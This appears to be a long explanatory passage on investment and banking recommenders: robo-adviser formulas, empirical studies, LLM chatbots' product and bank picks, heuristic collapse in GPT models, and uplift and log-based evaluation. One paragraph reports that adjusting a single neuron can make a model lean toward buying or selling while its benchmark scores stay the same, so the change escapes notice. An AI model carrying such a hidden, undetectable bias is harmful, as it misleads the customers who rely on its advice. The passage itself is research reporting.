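Rebalancing restores a portfolio's planned proportions. For example, a customer might have €5,200 in shares and €4,800 in bonds, with the planned 52% in shares. If the shares rise by 25% and the bonds don't change, shares make up 57.5% of the total. The service then sells €624 of shares and buys bonds to return to 52%.

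The simplest version of the theory behind step 3 has one risky asset, such as a world share fund, and one safe asset, such as a savings account. The share of the money to put in the risky asset is:

w = (μ − r) ÷ (γσ²)

Here μ is the expected return on the risky asset, r the return on the safe one, σ the volatility of the risky asset, and γ the customer's risk aversion. The formula comes from maximising r + w(μ − r) − ½γw²σ², the expected return minus a penalty for risk that increases with γ.

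Suppose the risky asset earns 4 percentage points more than the safe one on average and has a volatility of 16%. Then σ² is 0.0256, and a customer with risk aversion γ = 3 should put 0.04 ÷ (3 × 0.0256), or about 52%, in the risky asset. A customer with γ = 6 should put in about 26%. If each invests €10,000 and the risky asset falls by 30%, the first loses about €1,560 and the second about €780.

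Underestimating γ harms a customer more than overestimating it. If a customer's true γ is 3 but the service uses 6, the customer gets the cautious portfolio, which is worth as much to them as an extra 0.78% a year with no risk. The right portfolio would have been worth 1.04%, so the mistake removes a quarter of the benefit of investing. If the true γ is 6 and the service uses 3, the whole benefit disappears, and by the formula's measure the customer would be just as well off leaving everything in the savings account.

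Nobody can observe γ directly, and a questionnaire measures only things related to it. *Agentic AI* notes that sliders and projections also suggest to customers what kind of investor they are. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) reports that customers with similar profiles can get different recommendations because of small differences in how a service weights their answers.

Another option is to estimate γ from people's existing investments, but these can be misleading too. With the return and volatility above, a customer with only 4% of their savings in the risky asset would appear to have a γ of about 39, even if they had just never got round to investing more. *PreFER* (2026) proposes asking customers to score a suggested portfolio, then updating the estimate and suggesting another until they are satisfied. This at least lets customers react to an actual portfolio instead of an abstract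 question.

The expected return μ is also uncertain. With a volatility of 16%, even 50 years of data leave a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so a true average of 2% or 6% is consistent with a measured 4%. If the true average is 2%, the customer with γ = 3 should have 26% in the risky asset, the same share as the much more cautious customer above. Portfolios with many assets need estimates of each one's return and volatility and of how each pair moves together, so there is more room for error.

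These choices probably explain part of the difference between services. InvestmentNews' *When it comes to investment returns, not all robos measure up* describes a test in which the head of the wealth manager Condor Capital opened accounts at more than a dozen robo-advisers, using the same investor profile and aiming for 60% shares and 40% bonds each time. The accounts at eight firms earned between 5.55% and 10.75% in 2016.

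### Who gained from a robo-adviser

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool that a brokerage firm in India launched in July 2015. Unlike the services above, it recommends individual shares and has no risk questionnaire. By default, it calculates the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio from three years of daily prices, and customers chose a level of risk or return in fewer than 5% of uses. The calculation includes the customer's own shares and up to 15 others that the firm selects because they are easy to trade. The customer can then place all the orders with one click.

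The researchers compared customers before and after they first used the tool. Those with only one or two shares benefited most. They roughly doubled the number they held on average, their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. The change in the number of shares varied widely, and only about 38% of these customers held more afterwards.

Customers who already held more than ten shares ended up with slightly fewer, which makes sense because the tool can give a share a weight of zero. They paid more in trading fees and their returns did not improve, so the main financial effect in this group was probably more income for the broker.

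The tool also reduced some common mistakes among all types of users. One is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The gap between the proportion of gains and the proportion of losses that customers realized by selling fell by about 30%.

People may start using such a tool because they already plan to change their investments, which would make a before-and-after comparison misleading. The researchers therefore used phone records from days when the firm's human advisers called customers to promote the tool. They compared customers who answered and used the tool during the call with those whom advisers called on the same day but couldn't reach. Most of the results held up, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The test is not fully random, because the first group includes only the customers who agreed to use the tool, not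 everyone who answered.

The published version, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), still reports lower volatility and better returns for customers who had held few shares. It also finds slightly lower volatility for those who were already well diversified. The evidence that the tool spreads money across more shares is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers risk.

### Returns and costs since 2025

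Which robo-adviser performs best depends heavily on the period measured. Condor Capital's *The Robo Report (R) Edition 39 Covering the First Quarter of 2026* tracks 34 accounts at 24 providers. Schwab had the best return over one year because 49% of its portfolio was in international shares, which did better than American ones. SoFi led over three years because it held a lot of large, fast-growing American companies. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that services favouring such companies were still ahead in the third quarter of 2025. Choosing a robo-adviser by last year's return is therefore mostly a bet that the same part of the market will keep doing best.

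Fees are easier to predict. Morningstar puts the average fee for model portfolios at 0.35% a year at the end of 2025, compared with 0.61% for mutual funds, not counting the adviser's own fee. On €10,000 that earns 5% a year before fees, the difference adds up to about €2,800 over 30 years. But low fees leave providers little profit. ThinkAdvisor (2024) reports Condor Capital's view that this is why Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase left the retail robo-advice business.

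Customers can lose more through bad timing than through fees. *US Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) estimates that investors in US funds earned 1.2 percentage points a year less than the funds themselves over the ten years to 2025, because of when they bought and sold. That is over four times the fee difference above. A service that invests and rebalances automatically could avoid some of this loss, if customers leave it alone during a crash. But customers who were already diversified traded more after using the Indian tool.

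### Herding into the same assets

Recommenders can encourage herding, in which many investors buy or sell the same assets at the same time. A popularity list sends more customers to the assets that most people already own, and the method that copies experts gives everyone the same ten shares. If enough customers follow the advice, prices rise, and a price-based model may then rank those shares even higher.

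The greater danger is that many services sell risky assets at once. In the formula above, the risky share is inversely proportional to the square of volatility, so if a crisis doubles volatility from 16% to 32%, the customer with γ = 3 should cut the risky share from 52% to 13%. Services that follow such a rule with similar data would all sell at about the same time, which could push prices down and volatility up again. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes this risk in automated controls that react to the same volatility. It also cites August 2007, when investment funds with similar mathematical models and similar shares sold them at the same time.

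By contrast, robo-advisers that keep fixed proportions of each asset rebalance by buying more shares when share prices fall, which helps to steady prices. The danger therefore depends on which rule most services use and how many people use those services.

Chatbots could make herding worse. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 24% named herding as a concern. Using several companies' models may not help much. In experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. The paper notes that real markets may weaken or strengthen this effect. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* treats large-scale disruption as a smaller problem than advice that individual customers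 can't understand or check.

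## Chatbots and language models that recommend financial products

A robo-adviser asks every customer the same questions and puts the answers into a formula. A language-model assistant replies to whatever the customer types and may name a type of product, a brand or a particular fund. It has no fixed catalogue or eligibility check unless a firm adds them.

### From a question to a named product

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, calculating a probability for every possible next piece and picking one partly at random. Where a bank's name would fit, several names are possible, and a customer who asks once sees only one of the possible answers. *Which brands lead business banking in AI search in the United Kingdom?* (2026) describes a test that put the same question about small-business accounts to each chatbot up to 100 times. ChatGPT picked NatWest 70% of the time, and Gemini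 picked Starling Bank 93% of the time.

Language models learn from their training text which banks writers tend to mention when they discuss good accounts, and this makes the models more likely to suggest those banks. A model can also describe a bank accurately without ever suggesting it. *The Compressed Market* (2026), a study by the banking software company Backbase, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 82 American institutions by name, and 99.1% of the answers were accurate. When the questions named no bank, most of the 82 never came up.

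Customers usually send chatbots short messages. In *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), American adults who were asked to describe their finances to a chatbot wrote 43 words on average, and only 34% mentioned an amount in dollars. When details are missing, the model's advice has to rely on assumptions or stay general.

Web search gives a model newer information. The software sends queries to a search engine and adds the results to the text the model reads, which makes the names on those pages more likely to appear in the reply. But a model with a search tool may not use it. In an experiment in Ross and Lo's *One Size Fits None* (2026), the model never used the tool when it was merely available. It used the tool for 0.7% of clients when the instructions encouraged searching and for 99.9% when they required it.

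If the customer links a bank account, the software can add real balances and spending to the model's input, which can supply details missing from a short message. The assistant can also pass the request to a partner's app, such as a comparison site. The partner's recommender then ranks its own offers, and the chatbot presents the list.

### Who offers these assistants

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity answer anyone's questions about money. In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, 48% of respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months, most often ChatGPT. Saving and investing were the most common topics, at 49% each.

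Some financial companies offer apps inside chatbots. Intuit, which owns Credit Karma, agreed with OpenAI in November 2025 to offer its apps in ChatGPT, where users can look at credit options. In February 2026, the US comparison site Insurify released a ChatGPT app for comparing car insurance quotes.

Banks and fintech companies are also adding assistants to their own apps. Lloyds Banking Group in Britain announced one in November 2025. Mercury, a US fintech company for businesses, added Mercury Command in June 2026. Users can type an instruction and watch the software carry it out, according to PYMNTS's *Mercury Deploys Conversational AI Interface Across FinTech Platform* (2026). In August, Municipal Credit Union in New York was still planning its chatbot and hoped to use it to learn more about its members (Pizzolato, *Why Municipal Credit Union is developing its own chatbot*, 2026).

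Many of these tools run on models from the same few companies. Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals* reports that OpenAI's models powered about half of the AI uses disclosed by the world's largest banks in mid-2024 and a third by the end of 2025, as banks turned to Anthropic and Google. Those uses cover far more than advice to customers.

Customers have been slower to adopt banks' assistants than general chatbots. JD Power's *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026) reports that 28% of US bank and credit card app customers use them. These users were more satisfied with their bank overall than non-users were, but their satisfaction with the assistant dropped sharply when they needed help with fraud or a dispute.

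### Heuristic collapse

Good investment advice depends on many facts about the client. Heuristic collapse occurs when a language model bases its advice almost entirely on one or two of them, although the client gave many. It is hard to spot in a single conversation because the model may mention the client's age, income and debts without using them in its advice. Ross and Lo therefore looked for it across 1,000 invented clients.

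The clients differ in attributes including age (25 to 75), income, savings, debt, number of dependants, attitude to risk, investment experience and investment timeline. Ross and Lo generated the clients by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each attribute into slices and draws evenly from all of them. The attributes therefore vary almost independently, so researchers can tell which one changed the advice.

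Ross and Lo tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and the full version). They told each model to act as an experienced financial adviser and gave it a client's profile and a list of 20 products. The list included savings accounts, Treasury bonds, index funds, cryptocurrency and college savings plans. The model had to choose products, give each a percentage and explain its choice.

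To find out which client attributes mattered, Ross and Lo fitted a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the language model's answers. They grouped the products into seven asset classes, and for each class the surrogate uses the client's attributes to predict the percentage that the language model will allocate. The surrogate is either a random forest or a ridge regression (a linear formula that keeps its weights small), whichever predicts better. It also gives each attribute's contribution to the prediction, and Ross and Lo scale these contributions to add up to 1.

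They summarise the result as feature concentration:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here s₁ to sₖ are the shares of the k attributes. If one attribute has a share of 0.8 and two others have 0.1 each, FC is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If each of the three has a third, FC is 0.33. FC reaches its maximum of 1 when one attribute has the entire share. FC means little if the surrogate imitates the model badly, so Ross and Lo also report R², the share of the variation in the answers that the surrogate explains.

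GPT-4o's allocation to shares had an FC of 0.78 and an R² of 0.88. Self-reported risk tolerance alone had a share of 88.2%, and 0.882² is 0.78, so the other attributes added almost nothing. The table gives the weight of risk tolerance for the two main asset classes:

| Model | Shares | Shares, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
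| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance accounts for 57–88% of the weight across most models, but their detailed results for shares and bonds match this range only for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. The full GPT-5.4 weighted client attributes more evenly, and its allocation to cash sensibly depended most on how much money the client could access quickly.

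Web search helped unevenly. It cut the weight of risk tolerance from 82% to 42% in GPT-4o's allocation to cash, but the weight rose in GPT-5.4 Mini's allocations to shares and bonds. The paper states that search increased concentration (FC) by 16% in GPT-4o's allocation to shares. This can't be right if the weight of risk tolerance fell from 88% to 81%, because no split of the remaining 19% would push FC above 0.69.

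Search also made clients' portfolios more alike when GPT-5.4 recommended them. To measure the similarity of two portfolios, Ross and Lo add up the smaller of the two percentages for each product and divide by the sum of the larger ones. For example, a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and one of 40% shares and 60% bonds have a similarity of 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67. Without search, the average similarity was 0.36 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for GPT-4o. Search raised GPT-5.4's average by 0.07 and left GPT-4o's unchanged.

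GPT-4o relied most heavily on a single fact yet produced the most varied portfolios, probably because it chose funds within an asset class more or less at random. Two cautious clients could then hold different bond products for reasons unrelated to either of them.

Whether heuristic collapse is a fault depends partly on the theory of investing used to judge it. In the textbook formula that robo-advisers build on, risk aversion is the only personal fact that affects the share of risky assets, so a model that followed the formula exactly would have an FC of 1. Ross and Lo mention a 2025 study in which Fieberg and others found the same reliance on risk tolerance in 32 models and judged it broadly appropriate. Concentration can also be sensible for particular products. In all four models, whether the client had an education goal mattered most for tax-advantaged accounts, and a college savings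 plan is of little use to a client without that goal.

Ross and Lo argue that advisers must consider a client's capacity for loss as well as willingness to take risks. A 70-year-old who needs the money in three years can't afford a large loss, even if they report a high tolerance for risk. Ross and Lo add that people overstate their risk tolerance when markets rise and understate it after losses. These are good reasons to base a recommendation on more than one fact, but they don't establish how much weight each fact should have, and Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client.

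The invented clients are a weakness, as Ross and Lo acknowledge when they call for tests on realistic profiles. Because the attributes vary independently, some clients are implausible, such as a 25-year-old with millions in savings and a tiny income. The importance of an attribute also depends on how much it varies in the sample, so each attribute's share of the total importance would differ with real clients.

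OpenAI has since replaced all four models. Ross and Lo conclude that a more capable model alone won't solve the problem. But the weight of risk tolerance in allocations to shares fell from 88% in GPT-4o to 55% in GPT-5.4, so the GPT-4o figures are a poor guide to current chatbots.

### What ordinary people's questions produce

Few customers give a chatbot a complete profile. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore recruited 1,000 American adults online and kept 952 after removing vague and AI-written responses. Each person wrote three messages: a description of their finances, a question about spending and a question about investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year has four steps:

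1. The software draws messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in them with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 replies in up to 200 words.
3. A smaller model turns the reply into amounts to spend, save and put into each type of asset.
4. The simulation draws the next year's wages, job changes and market returns at random, based on US data.

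In one example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 a year after tax wants to go out more without sacrificing savings, and asks where to put money while interest rates are falling. The advice is to keep an emergency fund, invest automatically every payday in cheap index funds, and set up a separate account for fun. The smaller model turns this advice into $44,378 for spending, $12,445 for a share index fund and $5,400 for savings and bonds.

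For most people, this advice would be an improvement on what they do now:

| | Respondents' actual behaviour | After following one piece of advice | After following it every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own shares or share funds | About two-thirds | 5–10 percentage points more | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of savings in them | About 30% | About 5 points more | About 65% |
| Have under $10,000 saved | Over 20% in every age group | Fewer in every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

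GPT-5.2 also avoided an expensive mistake by recommending that nearly all the risky money go into diversified funds and only 2–3% into single shares or assets such as cryptocurrency and gold, even for people who held them. The recommended proportion in shares fell after about age 45, as standard theory suggests. The recommended saving rate was about 4 percentage points higher when a message mentioned inflation or a recession, and about 10 points lower when it mentioned financial hardship.

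The advice was worse in the details. Choukhmane and colleagues compared it with a life cycle model, which calculates the best plan for spending, saving and investing over a lifetime with uncertain wages and returns. Four differences stand out:

- GPT-5.2 told people to save a great deal. The life cycle model could reproduce its advice only for someone who values spending next year about 3% more than spending now, whereas most people prefer to spend sooner.
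- It favoured round numbers and rules of thumb. Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%, and 98% of retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule among advisers.
- After a job loss, simulated income fell by about half and recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even when the person had enough savings to cover the gap.
- It rarely told people to rebalance. If a rising market increased the proportion in shares, the advice usually left it there, whereas a robo-adviser would sell some.

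The advice depends partly on how the customer words the request. When people's own messages were replaced with a detailed one that listed every relevant fact and mentioned life cycle planning, GPT-5.2 used fewer rules of thumb and advised smaller spending cuts after job loss, but it still didn't rebalance. Messages from people with weaker financial knowledge led to about 4% less wealth at 60, and messages from people who had never asked an AI tool about money led to about 6% less. The advice also varied with the gender of the person asking.

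The answers varied when the researchers ran each respondent's messages through the process five times. For the median respondent, the standard deviation was $3,220 for a year's spending and 6.5 percentage points for the proportion of the portfolio in shares. Two answers to the same person would typically differ by about 7 points in the proportion in shares, or $3,700 of a $50,000 portfolio. Most of the variation came from GPT-5.2 writing different advice, since converting one fixed reply into numbers five times gave a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

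The team got similar results when it repeated the main analysis with two newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Both recommended more share ownership and larger savings while making the same mistakes. This weakens the idea that newer models will fix the problems, although OpenAI has released stronger models since.

The study is the best evidence that chatbots can give useful general advice, but its results are based on the assumption that people do exactly as the chatbot suggests, every year for life. The messages cover only spending and investing, not insurance, mortgages or credit cards.

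These results can be consistent with heuristic collapse even though the age of the simulated people clearly affects the advice, because the average can move in the right direction while a particular client's advice fails to account for something important. Shares also declined less with age than the life cycle model recommends, which fits the finding that age is a minor influence.

### Leanings towards particular investments

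A model may also favour some investments before it reads anything about the customer. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, measured one such leaning in five models whose internal weights are public. They gave each model equal numbers of matched reasons to buy and to sell a share, in random order, and repeated this for 427 shares. The score is:

leaning = (buy answers − sell answers) ÷ all answers

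A model with no leaning towards buying or selling scores 0, and one that answers "buy" 65% of the time scores 0.3. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-4-Scout leaned most strongly towards buying. Adjusting them until buy and sell answers were equally common changed about 30% of their decisions.

Park and colleagues make the adjustment by adding a constant to the signal of a single neuron, one of the many thousands of units inside the model. A larger constant makes the model steadily more likely to buy or sell, and its explanations change to match. The adjusted models did about as well as before on seven standard tests, so anyone who checked only their general ability would probably not notice the change. A firm that runs its own model could use this method to remove a bias or introduce one.

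*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two other studies that found language models prefer some companies to others. In one, the models tended to choose large companies' shares when the evidence conflicted, and in the other their confidence rose with the size of the company. Kong and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training text, because journalists write more about large companies that survived than about small ones that failed.

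The same problem can make a chatbot's past picks look better than they were. A model trained on text from 2025 may have read which shares did well in 2022, so asking it to choose shares for 2022 isn't a fair test. Of the 164 papers on language models in finance that Kong and colleagues reviewed, only 26.8% mention this problem, and 1.2% mention that leaving out failed companies makes results look better. Studies that report profitable share picks therefore deserve scepticism.

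Models' leanings for or against individual shares probably matter less to someone who asks a general question, since GPT-5.2 mostly recommended types of product. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, 59% of its replies mentioned high-yield savings accounts, compared with 3.5% of people's messages. Only 7% named a Vanguard product, 3.4% an iShares fund and 1.9% a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin. The tests of leanings on individual shares also used different models from the ones most customers use, and forced a choice between buying and selling.

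### Which banks the chatbots name

When customers ask for a bank, they get brands. Several companies count how often each one appears:

- EMARKETER's *AI Visibility Index* (2026) covers 5,600 ChatGPT answers from the first quarter of 2026. Capital One appeared in 21% of them, JPMorgan Chase in 17% and PayPal in 16%.
- Backbase collected 6,881 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in July 2026. Chase had 25% of all mentions, and the top five brands had 70%.
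- 5W's *Banking AI Visibility Index 2026* (2026), from a public relations firm, uses 66 questions and five assistants. Ally Bank led for high-yield savings and online current accounts.

Crosman (2026) reports in *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete* that JPMorgan had nearly a third of the "mindshare" across five assistants. In Switzerland, the established banks UBS, ZKB and Raiffeisen dominated AI answers in October 2025, according to Fintech News.

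The counts conflict in places. Wells Fargo is third in Backbase's ranking, with 10% of mentions, but isn't in the top 20 for any of 5W's questions. One reason may be that 5W tracks citations and Backbase counts names in the text. Several of the companies publishing these counts also sell services to banks that want to appear more often, which gives them a reason to make the problem look urgent.

Backbase's headline that 82% of institutions were never mentioned is misleading, partly because its list includes at least a dozen institutions where no consumer can open an account, such as the Federal Reserve Banks and Federal Home Loan Banks. The company also calls its 70% figure for the top five's share conservative, but it counts only brands on its own lists, and leaving out smaller brands makes that share larger.

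In Backbase's answers, Ally led on questions about low fees (39% of answers) and Chase led on trust and safety (45%). SoFi was 84th on the list by assets but third for how often answers about its market mentioned it, so size alone didn't decide the ranking. Chase appeared slightly more often than Ally in answers about savings accounts and interest rates, although Chase's standard savings account has long paid almost no interest. Some of those answers may have mentioned Chase to warn customers about the rate.

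Chatbots can recommend smaller banks when questions are more specific. In a few trial questions by Backbase, ChatGPT ranked Huntington first for small businesses when the question included "in Ohio", and ranked Frost Bank first in Texas. Without a location, ChatGPT mostly names national banks.

The websites that the assistants read help explain their choices. Forbes, NerdWallet and Bankrate supplied 20.5% of the citations that Backbase counted for ChatGPT and Claude. Global Finance's *Why Most Banks Are Losing the AI Search War* reports a 5W finding that Bankrate, Investopedia and Wikipedia supply 68%. Part of the difference may come from timing, because the sources change quickly. Temso's *Where AI Gets Its Business Banking Advice* (2026) found that Reddit was ChatGPT's most-cited site for business banking from July to mid-August 2026 but ranked 268th from mid-August to September. The recommendations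 a customer receives can therefore change even when no bank has changed its products.

Wells Fargo has added structured data to its website so that chatbots answer questions about the bank more reliably, according to Bain & Company's *How AI Rewrites the Rules of Brand Discoverability in Banking*.

*Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended Mercury far more often than licensed financial institutions in conversations about small-business banking. Mercury also came first for startup banking in an earlier index from Everything-PR (2026). Everything-PR, which has the same owner as 5W, had scheduled its next reading for September, but it is unclear whether the two results come from the same source.

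Backbase instead found that, for small businesses, chatbots named Chase most often (44%), followed by Bank of America (35%) and Wells Fargo (15%). The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since a startup founder and a shop owner want different things from an account. Backbase's method could also have missed Mercury, because it would not count a fintech outside its lists, however often the chatbots named it.

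The difference between a fintech and a licensed bank matters to the customer. Mercury, a fintech, offers accounts through partner banks, and its software may suit many startups better than a traditional bank's. But a company between the customer and the bank can fail. When Synapse, a US firm that connected fintech apps to banks, went bankrupt in 2024, many customers of those apps lost access for months to money that licensed banks were supposed to be holding.

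## Measuring whether a recommendation was good

Many tests of financial recommenders measure whether the system's list matched what customers went on to buy. It is also worth measuring whether the recommendations caused those purchases, whether the firm gained, and whether the customer gained.

Suppose a bank can show each customer either product A or product B. Of the customers who see A, 30% buy it, but 28% would have bought it anyway. For B, the figures are 10% and 3%. The table shows what happens per 1,000 customers, with made-up amounts for the gains and losses:

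| | Product A | Product B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers if the bank shows it | 300 | 100 | A |
| Buyers if the bank doesn't show it | 280 | 30 | |
| Extra buyers | 20 | 70 | B |
| Bank's profit from extra buyers | €2,000 (€100 each) | €700 (€10 each) | A |
| Extra buyers' own gain or loss | −€800 (−€40 each) | €2,100 (€30 each) | B |

A has the higher conversion rate, at 30% against 10%. B has the higher uplift, which is the change in purchase probability from showing the product, at 7 percentage points against 2. Neither measure depends on the last row, so both would be the same even if B harmed its buyers and A helped them.

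### Predicting a purchase and causing one

For purchases, the formula for uplift is:

uplift = P(customer buys if shown) − P(customer buys if not shown)

*Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing* (2018) defines it more generally as the expected outcome with the marketing action minus the expected outcome without it, so the outcome can also be an amount of money.

A firm can't observe what the same customer would do both with and without seeing a product, so it has to decide at random who sees it and compare the two groups. The simplest way to estimate uplift for particular kinds of customer is to train one model on the people who saw the product and another on those who didn't, then subtract the second prediction from the first. If the models predict a 12% and an 11% chance of buying, the estimated uplift is one percentage point. A one-point error in either model can erase or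 double that difference, so uplift is much harder to estimate than conversion.

Marketers divide customers into four types. Persuadables buy only if they see the offer, sure things buy either way, lost causes never buy, and sleeping dogs buy only if the firm leaves them alone. A model that ranks customers by predicted purchase puts many sure things at the top, and hit rates count their purchases as successes even though the offer didn't cause them.

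Counting clicks can greatly overstate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) examined products on Amazon whose traffic suddenly jumped. Even under an assumption that favors the recommender, only about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations were caused by them. The rest were "convenience clicks" by people who would have reached the product some other way. Bank customers may behave differently, but someone who opens an app to find a savings account could easily get there by tapping a savings banner.

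Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, tested uplift models on 13.98 million records from the advertising company Criteo. The 20% of customers with the highest predicted uplift accounted for 77.7% of the extra conversions. But the method that also estimated uncertainty confidently identified a positive effect of advertising for only 1.9% of customers and a negative effect for another 0.1%. Uplift models can therefore rank large groups well even when their predictions for nearly every individual are uncertain.

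Sleeping dogs can matter more than you would expect from that 0.1%. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a company that sent all its customers an offer to stop them leaving, and the share who left rose to 10%. When the company used an uplift model to choose 30% of customers for the offer, the share fell from 9% to 7.8%. The offer probably reminded some contented customers that they could leave. An insurer that writes to every policyholder before renewal runs the same risk.

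### When the firm doesn't gain

A recommendation can cause purchases and still lose money. Suppose the bank adds a €10 welcome bonus to product A. All 300 buyers collect it, including the 280 who would have bought anyway, so the bank spends €3,000 to earn €2,000. *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints* (2020) reports a real case from Booking.com, where a free benefit clearly increased bookings but cost more than it brought in. Purchases also differ in value. *FunnelCausalNet* (2026), a paper on coupons in online shops, points out that ranking customers by extra purchases can give a substantially different order from ranking them by extra sales value.

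In insurance and credit, the firm's gain also depends on who buys, because some customers cost more than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) reports on an experiment with about 11,000 insurance agents in China from August to November 2021. In their app, agents in the treatment group saw a score for how likely each customer was to buy, calculated from the customer's responses to advertisements on WeChat. The other agents could see the same responses but not the score.

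The score raised agents' sales by 14%, measured in premiums, and their commission income by 16%. But these agents also found out less about customers' risks for themselves, and the customers they brought in were riskier. The agents didn't move those customers to more expensive policies to compensate. The agency they sold through also earned more, while the insurers probably faced higher claims. Whether the firm gained can therefore depend on which firm in the chain is measured.

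### What investors buy and what makes money

In investing, researchers can compare how well a list predicts purchases with one measure of the customer's gain, because prices show what each recommended asset went on to earn. *Investors Are (Not) Always Right* (Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five assets. A customer later buys the first four on the list and one other, so the list scores 0.87 out of 1 for predicting purchases. Those four fall in price, and an equal investment in all five loses 5.6%.

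The two kinds of score should agree if customers choose well. Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues first tested this in a 2022 workshop paper, *On Transaction-Based Metrics as a Proxy for Profitability of Financial Asset Recommendations*, using data on Greek investors from January 2018 to March 2021. They tested 12 methods in the same way as in their later comparison on FAR-Trans, but on 29 dates, two weeks apart, starting on 1 July 2019. On each date, they scored each method's list of ten assets on how well it matched the customer's purchases over the next six months (nDCG@10) and, separately, on the assets' returns.

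The correlation between the two scores was −0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1. Every method that learned only from purchases lost money on average, between 3.4% and 6.5% over six months, while the average asset gained 10.3%. The researchers offered three explanations:

- **Poor investors.** The customers mostly missed the few assets that rose a lot, so a model that predicted their choices well missed them too.
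- **An unusual period.** The correlation dropped when the six-month windows began to include the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and took over half a year to recover. Customers had bought heavily as prices fell.
- **Too short a horizon.** The commonest average holding time was 15 to 18 months, so a purchase that looked bad after six months may have paid off later.

The 2025 paper tests these explanations on FAR-Trans, which runs to November 2022. With 61 dates instead of 29, the correlation was −0.13. That is statistically different from zero, but with about 1.5 million pairs of scores, almost any correlation would be. A correlation this small means that one score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The paper warns that predicting purchases correctly might lead customers to lose money, but a safer reading is that the purchase score barely predicts returns.

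The paper also proves that the two kinds of score are independent when averaged over every possible customer, because for each customer who is about to buy the winners there is another who is about to buy the losers. The scores therefore don't have to agree by definition, and whether they agree in practice depends on how real customers choose.

The evidence that customers were poor investors got stronger. They earned less than the market on average, but their median return was almost the same, which again suggests that they missed a few big winners. For the team's simulated customers, who always bought assets that were about to do well, the correlation rose only to +0.13, probably because the purchase score still depends on guessing which of 50 winning assets each customer picked.

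The pandemic explains less than it first seemed to. The correlation varied between −0.65 and 0.4 from date to date, but whether the market rose or fell predicted the correlation's sign only about half the time. Whether customers beat the market predicted it about 85% of the time. That is nearly true by definition, because purchases are a good guide to profit when they were profitable.

The correlation was slightly negative at horizons of one, three, six, nine and twelve months. The data end too soon to test longer horizons, which matter because nearly 80% of customers held their assets for more than a year on average. The returns also exclude share dividends and bond interest, so they understate what some long-term investors earned.

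Despite these gaps, the result is a good reason to report both scores. The team reviewed 35 published methods for recommending investments and found that the developers of only two had reported both. Neither score accounts for risk or the customer's goals, which also determine whether a recommendation was good.

### Why old logs flatter the system that produced them

A feedback loop can make even the purchase score misleading. Suppose an app shows each of 1,000 customers one product a month, and 10% of customers will buy whichever of two products they see. In the first month, the app shows each product to 500 people. By luck, 55 buy product C and 45 buy product D. The app then shows everyone the bestseller, C, and 100 people buy it in each of the next two months. The log now contains 255 sales of C and 45 of D.

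On this log, a system that always recommends C matches 85% of the purchases and one that always recommends D matches 15%. The two products are equally popular with people who see them, so the first system scores higher because the old system recommended C more often. Any new system that resembles the old one gets the same advantage. A model trained on the log will also learn to recommend C, which adds more sales of C to the next log.

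In this example, the bank could discover the mistake by counting how often it showed each product. C sold to 10.2% of the people who saw it (255 of 2,500) and D to 9% (45 of 500). Many logs don't include these counts. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues note that financial advisers' past suggestions may have influenced the purchases in their own data. Those purchases may therefore partly reflect the advisers' taste in shares rather than the customers'.

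### The inverse-propensity correction

Dividing by the number of showings works when the app treats all customers alike. When it shows a product to some customers more than others, a more general method gives each purchase a weight of one divided by the probability that the system would show that customer that product. This probability is called the propensity. To estimate how a new system would have done, researchers keep the cases where it would have shown the same product as the old one and calculate:

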